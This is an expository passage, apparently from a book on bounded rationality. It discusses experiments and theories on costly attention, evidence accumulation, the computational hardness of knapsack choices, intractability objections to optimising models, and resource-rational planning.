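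In the second experiment, 52 people said how many red balls they saw, for between 5 and 95 points and a prize of $40. The last two columns below are calculated from Dean and Neligh's estimates of the cost of information.

| Reward for a right answer | Actually right | Entropy cost | Entropy cost raised to a power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 67% | 52% | 67% |
| 40 points | 71% | 64% | 72% |
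| 70 points | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| 95 points | 75% | 79% | 74% |

Accuracy rose with the reward, but far more slowly than the entropy cost predicts. Under that cost, someone who is right 67% of the time when the reward is 5 points has a λ of about 7 points, and should make fewer than one mistake in half a million answers when the reward is 95 points.

Accuracy could rise less with reward than predicted for several reasons, even if the entropy cost is right. People may distort the chances that the points represent. But with the probability weights from the example of the 5% chance of $100, 95 points would still be worth about seven times as much as 5, and the predicted accuracy would still be 99%. People may also enjoy being right, a motive that *A robust measure of complexity* (Bronnikov and Tsakas, 2025) includes in a model of this kind. To produce these figures, that enjoyment would have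 to be worth about 160 points, well above the largest reward. Averaging people with different costs would also flatten the curve. But when Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy at different rewards, accuracy rose significantly less than predicted in 66 cases and more than predicted in only 8.

Sims's original version of the theory assumed that people have a fixed capacity for information, which they can direct but not increase. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, used the same data to show a problem with this assumption. People earned 3.34 points on average in the 5-point rounds, but would have earned 3.55 if they had looked as carefully as they did for 40 points. If their capacity were fixed, looking that carefully would have taken no extra effort, so they should have done it. Tasks that involved counting balls or recognising shapes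 gave similar results. But when people judged the size of an angle, Caplin and colleagues found no strong evidence that higher rewards improved accuracy. Perhaps people soon judge an angle as accurately as they can, whereas more counting keeps improving their accuracy with balls. If so, it is reasonable to assume a fixed amount of noise for some judgements but not for others.

The evidence on prior beliefs was mixed. In a third experiment, Dean and Neligh told 54 people how likely each answer was. Some participants' earlier choices implied that they should stop looking once one answer had a 75% chance of being correct, and 27% of them always gave that answer. Among those who should have kept looking, 7% always gave it. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but most of the people who should have stopped looking did not.

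### Fifty-one balls or sixty

Entropy depends only on how probable the possibilities are, not on what they look like. Under the theory, "Are there more than 50 red balls?" therefore takes the same effort to answer whether the screen shows 51 red balls or 60. In practice, the question is easier to answer with 60. In Dean and Neligh's last experiment, the number of red balls varied more widely around 50. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each ball further from that number, whereas the theory implies that it should not have risen at all.

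Economists have responded by changing the cost function. Hébert and Woodford (2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, add a cost for telling neighbouring possibilities apart, such as 50 red balls from 51. Accuracy then improves gradually with distance from the line, because a sudden jump would require telling close neighbours apart. To account for the slow response to rewards, Dean and Neligh raised the entropy cost to a power, with a best estimate of about 4. This makes the cost of a first glance very small and the cost of each further gain in certainty much larger. They also tried a more general formula for entropy, which did about as well.

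Hébert and Woodford's cost function expresses an idea about perception that researchers can test on other displays. The power has no such idea behind it and is justified mainly by its fit to the flat response. When Dean and Neligh fitted the second and last experiments together, the best model combined the neighbour-based cost with the more general entropy. It scored 624 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, against 1,681 for plain entropy. But when the same model could take different parameter values in each experiment, its two scores added up to only 357. The experiments had different participants and prizes, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a cost function that needs new parameter values for a slightly different ball-counting task does not transfer very well. The published version (Dean and Neligh, 2023) also concludes that a model needs to allow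 a more flexible response to rewards and make some displays harder to tell apart than others.

With no restriction on the cost function, the theory requires little more in the second experiment than that accuracy never falls as the reward rises. About 81% of participants showed no significant violation of its requirements. Only one of the 24 possible orders of four accuracy levels rises throughout, so the theory does rule something out, but the simpler idea that people try harder for more money predicts the same order. The general theory also includes some rival theories as special cases. Dean and Neligh point out that Simon's satisficing is one, because it is optimal for a suitable information cost. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) presents a test that also covers searching through options and taking in signals one after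 another, so a person who passes it might be doing any of these things.

### Evidence that builds up

Psychologists have a theory of the same sort of judgement that describes the process. In the drift-diffusion model, a person looking at the balls collects one scrap of evidence after another, each pointing weakly and unreliably towards red or blue, and keeps a running total:

total at time t = δ·t + random noise

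The drift δ measures how clearly the display favours the right answer. When the total reaches an upper threshold b, the person answers "red", and when it reaches −b, "blue". The model therefore predicts the answer and the time it takes together. If α measures the noise, the odds of being right are e^(δb/α²) to one. With α equal to 1, the predictions look like this:

| Drift (δ) | Threshold (b) | Right answers | Average time |
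| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 1.5 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 1.8 seconds |
| 0.5 | 4 | 88% | 6.1 seconds |

A less clear display makes people slower and less accurate. They can recover their accuracy by waiting for more evidence, but this takes much longer. The accuracy in the first and last rows is e²/(e² + 1), the same figure that rational inattention gave for a reward of 10. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell an easy display from a hard one that people had examined for four times as long.

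The simplest version, with a fixed threshold, has trouble explaining the common finding that when one person makes many similar decisions, the slow ones are often less accurate than the quick ones. They should be equally accurate, since the person always stops at the same total. Psychologists have often dealt with this by letting the starting point or the drift vary at random from one decision to the next. That improves the fit but doesn't explain why anyone would decide this way.

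### Knowing when to give up

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, looked for the reason in the decision-maker's beliefs. In their model, a person chooses between two items of uncertain value, and each moment of thought reduces the payoff by a constant amount. Further thought is worthwhile as long as the person expects the next moment to improve the choice by more than that amount.

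In the 1940s, statisticians solved a version of this problem in which the person knows how much better one item is but not which one. If the total is still close to zero after a long time, this person concludes that the evidence so far has been noise and in effect starts again, so the best threshold never changes. Fudenberg and his co-authors assume that the person doesn't know the size of the difference either. A total still near zero then suggests to the person that the items are about equally good and that more thought would be wasted, so the best threshold shrinks to zero in the long run.

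The fitted thresholds have the form 1/(g + h·t). If g and h are both 0.2, the threshold falls from 5 at the start to 2.5 after one second and 1 after four. If drift and noise are both 1, decisions made after one second are right 92% of the time, and decisions made after four seconds 73% of the time. The people who think longest do worst because their early evidence was inconclusive.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which 39 hungry people chose between snacks that they had already rated. For all but three of them, a falling threshold fitted significantly better than a constant one. The raw times were weaker evidence, as only 12 people differed significantly in how long they took over right and wrong choices, though all 12 were faster when they were right. A choice counted as right if the person picked the snack with the higher rating, which is an imperfect guide to what somebody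 wants at that moment. Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, avoided this problem by asking participants to judge which way most of a cloud of dots was moving. A right answer paid more when the majority was larger. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, quick decisions were again more accurate, and a falling threshold fitted better than a constant one.

Optimal stopping has the same weakness as rational inattention with a free choice of cost. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the cost of time can vary in any way during a decision, practically any threshold is optimal for some cost. Their model rules out some behaviour only because they hold the cost constant and specify the person's initial beliefs.

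Response time alone may also be an unreliable measure of a problem's difficulty, according to *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (2024). People may answer quickly because a problem is easy or because they have given up on it. Bronnikov and Tsakas prove that, in their model, for any task a person bothers to think about, there is a more complex one that they will always put less effort into, however large the reward. Accuracy helps distinguish easy problems from those people have given up on, since quick answers to easy problems are usually right.

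### How far the two theories have merged

Hébert and Woodford show in *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling* that, in many cases, a person who gathers evidence optimally over time will make each choice exactly as often as a rationally inattentive person with a suitable cost function. Both the entropy cost and the charge for neighbours can arise this way. An economist can therefore read a cost function as a summary of this process, which makes the function less arbitrary. The derivation still assumes that finding the best way to gather evidence takes no effort, and the same difficulty returns when people have to decide how far ahead to plan.

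Merging the theories doesn't by itself repair their predictions. For two equally likely displays and a fixed threshold, the average time needed to reach accuracy q is proportional to

(2q − 1) · ln(q/(1 − q))

If time has a constant cost, someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right about 98% of the time for 95 points. This prediction is less extreme than the one from entropy, but still far above the 75% that Dean and Neligh observed.

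Each theory also covers cases that the other doesn't. Rational inattention applies to any number of options and predicts which facts people will ignore. Matějka and McKay consider a traveller who is equally likely to take a train or a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that the traveller knows to be identical, the standard choice formula predicts that the traveller will take the train on only a third of trips. A rationally inattentive traveller treats the two buses as one and takes the train as often as before. The basic drift-diffusion model takes the stream of evidence as given, so it can't predict what people will look at.

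The usual form of rational inattention doesn't predict how long people take to decide. Dean and Neligh inferred attention entirely from choices, so their results can't show whether people looked longer for 95 points than for 5. The drift-diffusion model with a fixed threshold predicts that reaching 75% accuracy should take about 2.3 times as long as reaching 67%, if the display is equally clear each time.

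## Filling a knapsack: choices too hard to compute

Anyone patient enough can count 100 balls, but in other problems, such as the knapsack problem, all the facts are on the screen and people still can't tell whether they have the right answer. A person is given a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and a bag with a weight limit. They must find the selection that fits in the bag and has the highest total value.

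Suppose the bag holds 10 kilograms and there are three items.

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value | Value per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |

An obvious rule is to keep taking the item with the most value per kilogram until nothing else fits. Computer scientists call this the greedy algorithm. Here it selects A, which is worth 12 and leaves 4 kilograms of space, too little for either B or C. Taking B and C instead would fill the bag and give a total value of 18.

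Checking every selection would avoid this mistake. Three items allow only eight selections, counting the empty bag, but each extra item doubles the number, because every earlier selection can now come with or without it. Ten items allow 1,024 selections, and 30 allow about a billion. A computer that checked a billion selections a second would need more than 36 years for 60 items and more than 37,000 years for 70.

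Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the time grows with the cube of the size, for example, a problem twice as large takes eight times as long. No known exact method for the knapsack problem is efficient in the worst cases, so the problem is intractable, like the travelling salesman problem. Both are NP-hard, so an efficient method for either would yield efficient methods for a large class of other problems. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

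Shopping has the same form if prices replace weights and a budget replaces the bag. The difficulty comes from goods that people can't buy in part. If the three items were sacks of grain that a shop would split, a shopper following the greedy rule would buy all of A and four fifths of B, for a value of 19.2, which is the best possible. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021), in *The complexity of the consumer problem*, suggest that households might cope with indivisible goods by copying one another or by mental accounting, which means keeping separate budgets for things like food and clothes. Thirty goods allow about a billion selections, but dividing them among three fixed budgets of ten goods each leaves only 3 × 1,024, or 3,072, to check.

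### Twenty people and eight knapsacks

Complexity theory describes idealised machines, and nobody has a formal description of how the brain computes. Whether the theory applies to people is therefore an open empirical question, as Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski point out in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*. To investigate it, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight knapsack problems with 10 or 12 items each. Participants clicked on items to add or remove them while the screen showed the total weight and value. They had two four-minute attempts at each problem and earned up to $4 per attempt, depending on the value they reached.

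Participants found the best selection in 37% of attempts. They tried about 14 full bags per attempt, and 14 random full bags would have included the best one about 10% of the time. The value they reached averaged 97.4% of the optimum, compared with 85.3% for a random full bag.

Success ranged from 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest. Murawski and Bossaerts explain much of this difference with a number, k, from a method by the computer scientist Sartaj Sahni. The method tries every way of putting k items in the bag first, then fills the remaining space with the greedy rule. A problem's k is the smallest number for which this finds the best selection. In the three-item example, k is 1, because once B is in the bag, A no longer fits and the greedy rule adds C. Problems with a higher k require keeping more items in mind at once, and people solved them less often. The same pattern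 appeared in an earlier study that gave these eight problems to 124 people, and in *Not so smart?* (2023), an experiment on "smart" drugs in which participants solved about half of the problems.

The participants' clicks suggest why k matters. They usually began with the items with the most value per kilogram, as the greedy rule does, and then swapped items to find a better set. On problems with a high k, people who swapped several items at once did better than those who swapped one at a time. Participants seldom removed a wrong item they had added early, so a poor first bag tended to lead to a poor final one.

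Many of the people who found the best selection seem not to have known it was the best. Of the people who solved a problem on their first attempt, 31% failed on the second. The screen showed the value of a selection, but not whether another selection was worth more.

### What a classical model predicts

A classical model in which thinking takes no time or effort predicts that people will find the best selection every time, because the choice involves no risk or hidden information. People failed to find it in 63% of attempts, but the model's prediction of the value they would get was off by less than 3%. If pay was strictly proportional to value, the average participant lost about ten cents per attempt.

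Adding a cost of effort explains why people might settle for less than the best, but they should then stop as Stigler's buyers do, once further search isn't worth its cost. Murawski and Bossaerts report that the average gain fell to zero early in an attempt and that people kept searching long afterwards. They regard this as violating a basic economic principle, but the finding doesn't establish a violation. Somebody with 97% of the best value doesn't know that it is 97%, and may reasonably expect to find a better selection even if most people in that position don't find one. Testing the principle would require knowing what participants believed about the selections they hadn't tried.

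Participants also came closer to the best value on the problems that fewer of them solved, with a correlation of 0.84 across the eight problems. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that people put more effort into harder problems, and wonder how they could tell which problems were harder. A simpler explanation is that some problems have many selections worth almost as much as the best one. People would then easily get close to the best value but rarely reach it, however hard they tried.

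Models of attention costs do not predict the effect of k. The entropy cost depends only on how likely each answer is. An economist could choose a cost that rises with k, but the idea would come from a theory of algorithms.

Murawski and Bossaerts also claim that the classical model fails even as an as-if explanation. The model assumes that people can rank all their options, and Murawski and Bossaerts argue that people effectively can't when a problem is intractable. Yet their participants could rank any two bags by comparing the totals. They just could not find the best of the roughly 1,400 full bags that an average problem allowed. The repeated attempts are better evidence against maximisation, since someone who maximises value would not find the best bag on the first attempt and choose a worse one on the next.

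### Measuring hardness without knowing the method

Sahni's k measures how hard a problem is for one kind of algorithm. Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, looked for measures that apply to any method and to several kinds of problem. They asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether any set of items that fits in the knapsack is worth at least a given target.

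| Problem | Size | Time allowed | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knapsack: can the bag hold the target value? | 6 items | 25 seconds | 83% |
| Travelling salesman: is there a route this short? | 20 cities | up to 40 seconds | 85% |
| Logic: can these switches turn on every light? | 5 variables | up to 110 seconds | 87% |

The knapsack results came from an earlier experiment, and 47 new participants worked on the other two problems.

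One of their measures is based on how demanding the question is. In the knapsack problems, the bag could hold a little over 40% of the total weight. The answer is nearly always yes if the target is below 40% of the total value, and nearly always no if it is above 85%. Between 60% and 65%, about half of random problems have a solution, and computers take longest on average. People found these problems harder too. For the same person, the odds of answering correctly were about a quarter of the odds on the other knapsack problems. The same comparison gave about a fifth for the logic problems and an eighth for the routes. People did worse on the hard logic problems and routes despite putting in more effort, spending about 16 seconds longer on the logic problems and 5 seconds longer on the routes.

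That measure gives only an average for problems of a certain type. To compare individual problems, Franco and colleagues calculated how far the target is from the best value that anyone could reach:

gap = |target value − best attainable value| / total value of all items

In the three-item example, the items are worth 30 in total and the best selection is worth 18. A target of 27 (a gap of 9/30, or 0.3) is obviously out of reach, but a target of 19 (a gap of only 0.03) takes more care to rule out. The gap explained 47% of the variation in accuracy between knapsack problems and 74% between route problems, but only 17% between logic problems, where the gap is the same for every solvable problem.

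A smaller gap made people less accurate even on problems that had no successful route. Such problems have no successful route to find, whatever the gap, so Franco and colleagues infer that people don't simply try one route after another. They think people rule out whole groups of possibilities at once.

The gap is less specific to computation than it looks. Suppose people roughly guess how much value the bag could hold and compare this guess with the target. They will make more mistakes when the two are close, just as they make more mistakes judging whether most of 100 balls are red when 51 are red than when 60 are. The neighbour-based attention cost that Hébert and Woodford proposed would predict the same. Complexity theory adds a definition of closeness that works for bags, routes and switches alike, and a way to generate hard problems in advance without solving them.

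### Can a mind compute an intractable function?

These experiments compare harder and easier versions of a problem. A more ambitious argument concerns what any mind could do. In *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (2014), van Rooij, Wright and colleagues direct this argument at psychologists who work out the best possible behaviour for a task and then propose that people behave that way. It applies equally to an economist who predicts that shoppers will always buy the best basket.

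1. The theory implies that people's choices match a certain function, which assigns the best option to every situation the theory covers.
2. If the function is intractable, no procedure can work it out in a realistic time for all of those situations.
3. People make everyday choices in minutes or less.
4. Their choices therefore do not match the function, and the theory is false as it stands.

The intractability objection applies even if nobody calculates consciously and the theory does not describe a mental process, because unconscious processes and networks of neurons cannot compute an intractable function efficiently either. It therefore still applies if, as the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford had argued, people can behave optimally without calculating what is optimal, just as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues report that claims of intractable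 problems being solved in nature have always turned out to be unfounded, including the claim that soap bubbles find the shortest network connecting a set of points. Evolution could not have stored the answers in advance either, because people keep meeting situations that none of their ancestors faced.

In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (2010), van Rooij, Wright and Wareham reject the idea that people use heuristics to compute the function. In the three-item problem, the theory predicts that a shopper will take B and C, while the greedy heuristic predicts A. If the shopper takes A, as the heuristic predicts, the theory is wrong. They conclude that the theorist should revise the theory until it describes what the heuristic does.

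### Hard problems may be rare

Intractability describes a problem's worst cases, and everyday cases may be much easier. If weights are small whole numbers, for example, one can fill in a table of the best value for every weight limit, adding one item at a time. With 50 items and a limit of 100 kilograms, the table has about 5,000 entries, while there are more than a million billion possible selections. The knapsack problem becomes intractable only when the numbers can have many digits.

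Van Rooij and colleagues accept this and base their own remedy on it. A theory of choice can be limited to the conditions people normally meet, just as an explanation of how birds fly need not cover storms in which they can't. If the limited problem is tractable, it is harmless to say that people behave as if they were solving the general one. The theorist must then state the limits, and should expect people to do worse outside them. Economists who assume that consumers maximise have seldom stated such limits.

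The worst-case objection is stronger when intractability is used to explain the experiments. Twelve items allow only 4,096 selections, which a computer can check in an instant. Murawski and Bossaerts's participants failed because they searched slowly and remembered little, not because the number of selections would be enormous with 70 items. The table of best values would not have helped them much, since it takes far more memory than people have. Complexity theory was useful for predicting which small problems people would find hardest, and those predictions depend less on the worst cases.

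### Is close enough good enough?

An economist may also answer that people need only come close to the optimum, which is a good reply for the knapsack problem. With k fixed at 3, Sahni's method always finds a selection worth at least 75% of the best one, and its running time grows no faster than the fourth power of the number of items. Higher values of k guarantee a higher percentage but take longer. The participants' 97.4% suggests that people can get close too.

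But selections close in value can contain different items, as A and the pair B and C do. Across the eight problems in the experiment, the correlation between a selection's value and its distance from the best one, measured by the number of items to swap, averaged only −0.22. For an economist, this is a problem when predicting which goods a household will buy, but not when predicting its welfare.

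Approximation can also be intractable, in each of the three senses that Van Rooij and colleagues list: an answer of nearly the same value, an answer with a similar structure, or an answer that is probably right. For example, a common model of reasoning represents beliefs as a network of causes and effects with probabilities attached. Finding the exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them. Van Rooij and colleagues think that functions with tractable approximations are the exception, and that anyone who relies on an approximation should first show that it is feasible.

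*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) extends this to choices under uncertainty. Suppose an investor knows exactly how a company's condition, bookkeeping, managers and auditor combine to produce its annual report. To revise beliefs correctly, the investor needs the probability of this report both if the company is sound and if it is not. That means working out how many combinations of chance events would have led to the report, and even sixty coin tosses have more than a billion billion combinations.

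Liu proves that no efficient procedure can find the best action for every process of this kind, unless one action is best whatever the truth is. The proof relies on a standard assumption in complexity theory, similar to the belief that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. The result holds even if only two different reports are possible. This is a problem for the entropy cost in rational inattention, because by that measure a report with only two possible forms contains very little information, at most the answer to one yes-or-no question, yet working out what it implies may be intractable.

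Accepting a worse answer doesn't gradually make the problem easier. Suppose the investor earns 10 for buying shares in a sound company or selling shares in an unsound one, 2 for doing the opposite, and 6 for holding cash in either case. Holding cash guarantees at least 60% of the best expected payoff without reading the report. Under standard assumptions, no efficient procedure can guarantee 61% of that payoff after every possible report from every possible process.

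The investor's prospects are better if they only need to do well on average and the number of possible reports is not too large. They can then simulate the process many times for a sound company and many times for an unsound one, count how often each report appears, and act on those counts, with a small risk that the sample is misleading. The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible reports, and halving the shortfall from the best payoff takes about four times as many simulations. Liu sees this as a justification for models in which people learn from samples.

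Like van Rooij's argument, the theorem is about a single procedure that must work in every case. Liu acknowledges that particular reports may be easy to interpret, and presents no evidence about people. A method can also be efficient in the technical sense but too slow to use.

### Is consistent behaviour easier than maximising?

In the reply that draws most on economics, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2011) question whether consumer theory implies an intractable function at all. The theory assumes that a consumer has a utility function but does not specify which one. In *A revealed preference approach to computational complexity in economics*, they prove that no record of purchases could show that a consumer was maximising a function too hard to maximise. If a set of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function, it is also consistent with maximising one that is easy to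 maximise. They write in a companion letter, *Complexity and economics* (2011), that this holds for every budget the consumer might face.

A simplified case makes the result less surprising. Suppose an economist has records of 50 shopping trips, and the choices never contradict one another. The economist can rank the 50 baskets so that the one bought on each trip is above any others the shopper could have afforded on that trip. A shopper who goes down this list and buys the first basket within the budget will reproduce all 50 choices, with at most 50 checks per trip. The shopper's real tastes might be far more complicated, but the economist couldn't tell from these records.

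The theorem shows that even if maximisation is intractable, it doesn't follow that consumers do not maximise anything. It is less useful to an economist who has specified a utility function and wants to predict what people will buy. Many functions, some easy to maximise and some hard, fit the first 50 trips but predict different purchases on the next one. The theorem also shows how little consumer theory rules out when economists can choose the utility function after seeing the data. It covers only the theory of the consumer, so theories that require people to compute an equilibrium of a game, for instance, would need a separate proof.

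In the knapsack experiment, the researchers set the items' values by paying participants for them. An economist could still attribute a participant's wrong choices to a private liking for those items, but this would not explain why people who found the best bag on their first attempt so often chose a different one on the second, unless they were indifferent between the two or their tastes had changed within the session. It also would not explain why such tastes appeared more often in problems with a high k. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman's reply is therefore strongest where economists know least about what people want.

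### The same objection to resource-rational models

Resource-rational analysis can run into the same problem, even though it accounts for the time and effort that computation takes, because somebody has to find the best procedure. In the knapsack problem, a person would have to compare the greedy rule, the greedy rule followed by single swaps, the greedy rule followed by double swaps, and many others, across all the problems they might face. This search can easily be harder than the original problem.

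The theory's supporters propose that people use one heuristic to choose among others, and that evolution supplied them all. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) prove that evolution's task, as the theory defines it, is also intractable. The same is true of evolution's task under Gigerenzer's account of simple rules suited to their environment, and under the view that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. Evolution could find classical rationality efficiently, but no mind could carry it out efficiently in every situation.

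This objection is weaker in one respect than the one against classical models. Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish the difficulty of computing a function from the difficulty of discovering which function is best. A shopper can easily follow the greedy rule, no matter how hard it was for evolution or experience to find it. So a resource-rational model can describe a choice that people can make, even if it doesn't explain how they came to make it that way.

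Its supporters can also reply that evolution only had to find a good set of heuristics for ordinary conditions, not the best set for all conditions. That is plausible, but it relies on easy cases and approximate answers, the same two defences economists use for the consumer. This reply also weakens the model's predictions. If people's procedures are merely good, a modeller cannot calculate the best one and assume people use it, but needs evidence of what they do, such as the record of clicks in the knapsack experiment.

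## Planning several moves ahead: how much thinking is worth its cost

A person filling a knapsack can stop at any time, but can't tell how much they would gain by searching further. Anyone who plans several steps ahead has the same problem. A chess player who considers one more reply may find a better move, but doing so uses up her time, and each extra step multiplies the number of lines of play she could examine. She has to decide how much to think and which lines to think about. Cognitive scientists took their main answer to this problem from artificial intelligence.

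In the late 1980s and 1990s, Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and other AI researchers looked for a standard for judging programs that run on limited hardware and have to act before the situation changes. No machine could achieve perfect rationality, so they called a program bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better. By definition, some program always meets this standard.

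Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the standard to people. On their account, the best procedure h for a decision is the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of running h

where h can be any procedure that the brain is able to carry out. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the time and attention. To explain a piece of behaviour, a modeller describes the problem that people are solving, then assumes a set of basic mental operations and a cost for each. The modeller works out the best procedure that these operations allow and compares it with what people do, including how long they take. If the two don't match, the modeller revises the assumptions and tries again.

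### What a thought is worth

Suppose option A pays 5, and option B pays either 0 or 12 with equal chance. Someone who has to choose at once should take B, which pays 6 on average. If they can inspect B first, half the time they will find 12 and take it, and half the time they will find 0 and take the 5 from A. Their average payoff is then (12 + 5)/2 = 8.5. Inspecting B raises their average payoff by 2.5, so they should do it if it costs less than that.

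Thinking is valuable only if it might change the choice. If A paid 1, inspecting B would raise the average payoff only from 6 to 6.5. If A paid 13, inspecting B would be a waste of time, because A would be better whatever B paid.

An economist could do the same calculation for one of Stigler's buyers, but Lieder and Griffiths see two differences between his theory and theirs. Stigler accounted for what it takes to get information, such as the time spent visiting another shop, but not for the time and effort of thinking about it. His buyers also have to work out how long to search, whereas Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution and learning have usually solved that problem, so people only have to follow the resulting rule.

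### Clicking through a plan

A plan involves many such inspections, and each one affects which inspection is worth making next. The psychologist Frederick Callaway and his colleagues made these inspections visible by turning each into a mouse click. People guided a cartoon spider through a web in three moves. Every stop hid a gain or a loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Before moving, people could click on a stop to see its value, but each click made them wait three seconds. *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies* describes another version in which people pay a fee for each click instead.

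Callaway's group calculated the best possible way to click. After every click, their optimal model compares the cost of another click with the expected improvement in the final route, allowing for any clicks that might follow. Its only adjustable number, apart from those that describe random errors, is the cost of a click.

The rival models use three standard ways of searching. Breadth-first search looks at every possible first step before any second step, depth-first search follows one route to its end before starting another, and best-first search continues whichever route looks best so far. The researchers combined each of these with every possible selection of four shortcuts, including none, to make 48 models. The shortcuts are Simon's satisficing, stopping when one route is far enough ahead of the next best, abandoning routes that start badly, and looking only a certain number of steps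 ahead.

In the first experiment, 95 people each planned 25 routes and could click only on stops next to the start or next to one they had already opened. They earned about five points more per route than random clicking would have, and about one point less than the best possible for the number of clicks they made. About 82% of their clicks continued a route that looked best at the time, compared with 52% for random clicking. The optimal model gave the best predictions for 45 people, and some version of best-first search did for 41. These results are weak evidence for optimal planning because best-first search is nearly optimal in this web, so people who always search that way would look the same as people who had adapted to it.

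A less obvious but more informative prediction was that people who click a lot should keep to the best-looking route less often. Someone who finds clicking easy can hold out for an exceptional route, and an unexplored route is more likely to be exceptional than one that already looks fairly good. People who clicked more did keep to the best-looking route less often, with a correlation of −0.48, or −0.35 after the researchers accounted for every route being equally good at the first click.

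The second experiment changed the task so that the best search order differed between groups. Nearly 300 people chose among four routes of five steps each. For one group, the large gains and losses were all on the first step, so the best strategy was to compare first steps, much as breadth-first search does. For another, they were all on the last step, so it was best to look straight at the end of a route, as in depth-first search. For a third, they could be on any step, which again favoured best-first search. Each group searched in the way that suited its version of the task, so no single search order could explain all three.

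The optimal model gave the best predictions for the first two groups. For the third, a best-first search that stopped when one route was far enough ahead predicted better. Across all the experiments, the optimal model beat the combinations of shortcuts in seven of the eight environments. The researchers scored every model on choices they had not used to fit it, which made the comparison fair to the more flexible models.

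People departed from the optimum more clearly once they could click on any stop. When the largest amounts were at the end, they sensibly started there and worked backwards. But when the amounts were equally large everywhere, 92% of their clicks opened a stop only after the one before it, compared with 76% for the optimal model. Searching forwards reduced their performance very little. In a final experiment, 93 people planned road trips and typed in the names of cities to see hotel prices. The optimal model predicted their searches best only after the researchers added a parameter for this forward bias. Without it, breadth-first search predicted them better.

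Callaway and his colleagues suggest that thinking forwards is easier because one can imagine the consequences of an action, while thinking backwards requires working out which action could have led to a given result. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data. The clicking task also resembles gathering information as much as it resembles thinking, and people doing it don't have to remember what they have already worked out, as they would in a board game.

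### Four in a row

In principle, a player can solve a board game by backward induction, as the house seller did with three days of offers. The player starts with every possible final position and notes who has won. A position one move earlier is winning if at least one move leads to a win, and the player works back in this way to the present position. A classical model predicts that people will choose one of the best moves found by this method.

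Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can solve it in their head. Their model of a player gives each position a rough score by counting certain patterns of pieces. It then looks ahead with best-first search, following the highest-scoring moves for each side and dropping moves that score poorly. The scores contain random errors, and before each move the model leaves out some of the patterns at random to imitate a player's inattention.

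The researchers fitted the model to 40 people who played each other without time limits, and it predicted 41% of the moves they had held back from the fitting. A random guess would be right one time in 36 on an empty board and one time in 16 when 20 squares are full. They also tried 22 other versions of the model and found that good predictions required scores based on patterns, looking ahead, and oversights.

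In a second experiment, the researchers fitted the model to people's games and used it to predict their answers to different questions about the same game. When people had to choose between two moves in positions selected to be difficult, the model predicted their choice 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did better than backward induction, which predicts that people always make a correct move and pick at random if there are several.

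Response times and eye movements also supported the model. Its predictions of how long each move would take had an average correlation of 0.35 with the actual times. The squares it visited while searching resembled those that players looked at, with a correlation of 0.54, although the eye-tracking experiment had only ten participants. Two models that predict the same moves could easily differ on these measures, and a model that uses backward induction makes no predictions about them.

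Thirty other people played over five sessions, and their ratings rose by about 90 points on the scale used in chess, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the points to looking further ahead and 46 to fewer oversights. But they can infer how far ahead people look only through the model, which gives an estimate of four to six moves, more than players say they plan. The model stops searching at a random point, often long after its choice has stopped changing. A more sensible stopping rule gives lower estimates. The finding that practice makes people plan further ahead holds under both rules, so it is more reliable than any particular number of moves.

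The researchers also limited people to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. By the model's measure of planning, people looked further ahead when they had more time, as expected if the measure works. But they didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit. The model doesn't explain why having more time would make people less attentive.

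The four-in-a-row model is computational but not resource-rational, because the researchers used each player's moves to estimate how much that player searches, instead of calculating how much search would be worthwhile. The model's success is a good reason to describe the steps of planning, but it doesn't show that people choose those steps well. To judge that, we need to know how much thinking would have helped. A chess program can estimate this by comparing the moves it finds after a short and a long search. The psychologist Evan Russek and his colleagues found in a large set of online chess games that players spent more time on positions where more computation would help more. Players therefore adjust their thinking in the right direction, though they might still think far too much or too little overall.

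### Directed cognition

*Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition*, by the economists Gabaix and Laibson (2005), proposes a model called directed cognition. In it, a person estimates how much each possible next thought would improve the choice if it were the last thought before choosing. They carry out the most valuable one and repeat the process until no thought is worth the effort. Unlike backward induction, which starts from the end and has to cover every possibility, directed cognition starts from the present and ignores whatever looks unlikely to affect the choice.

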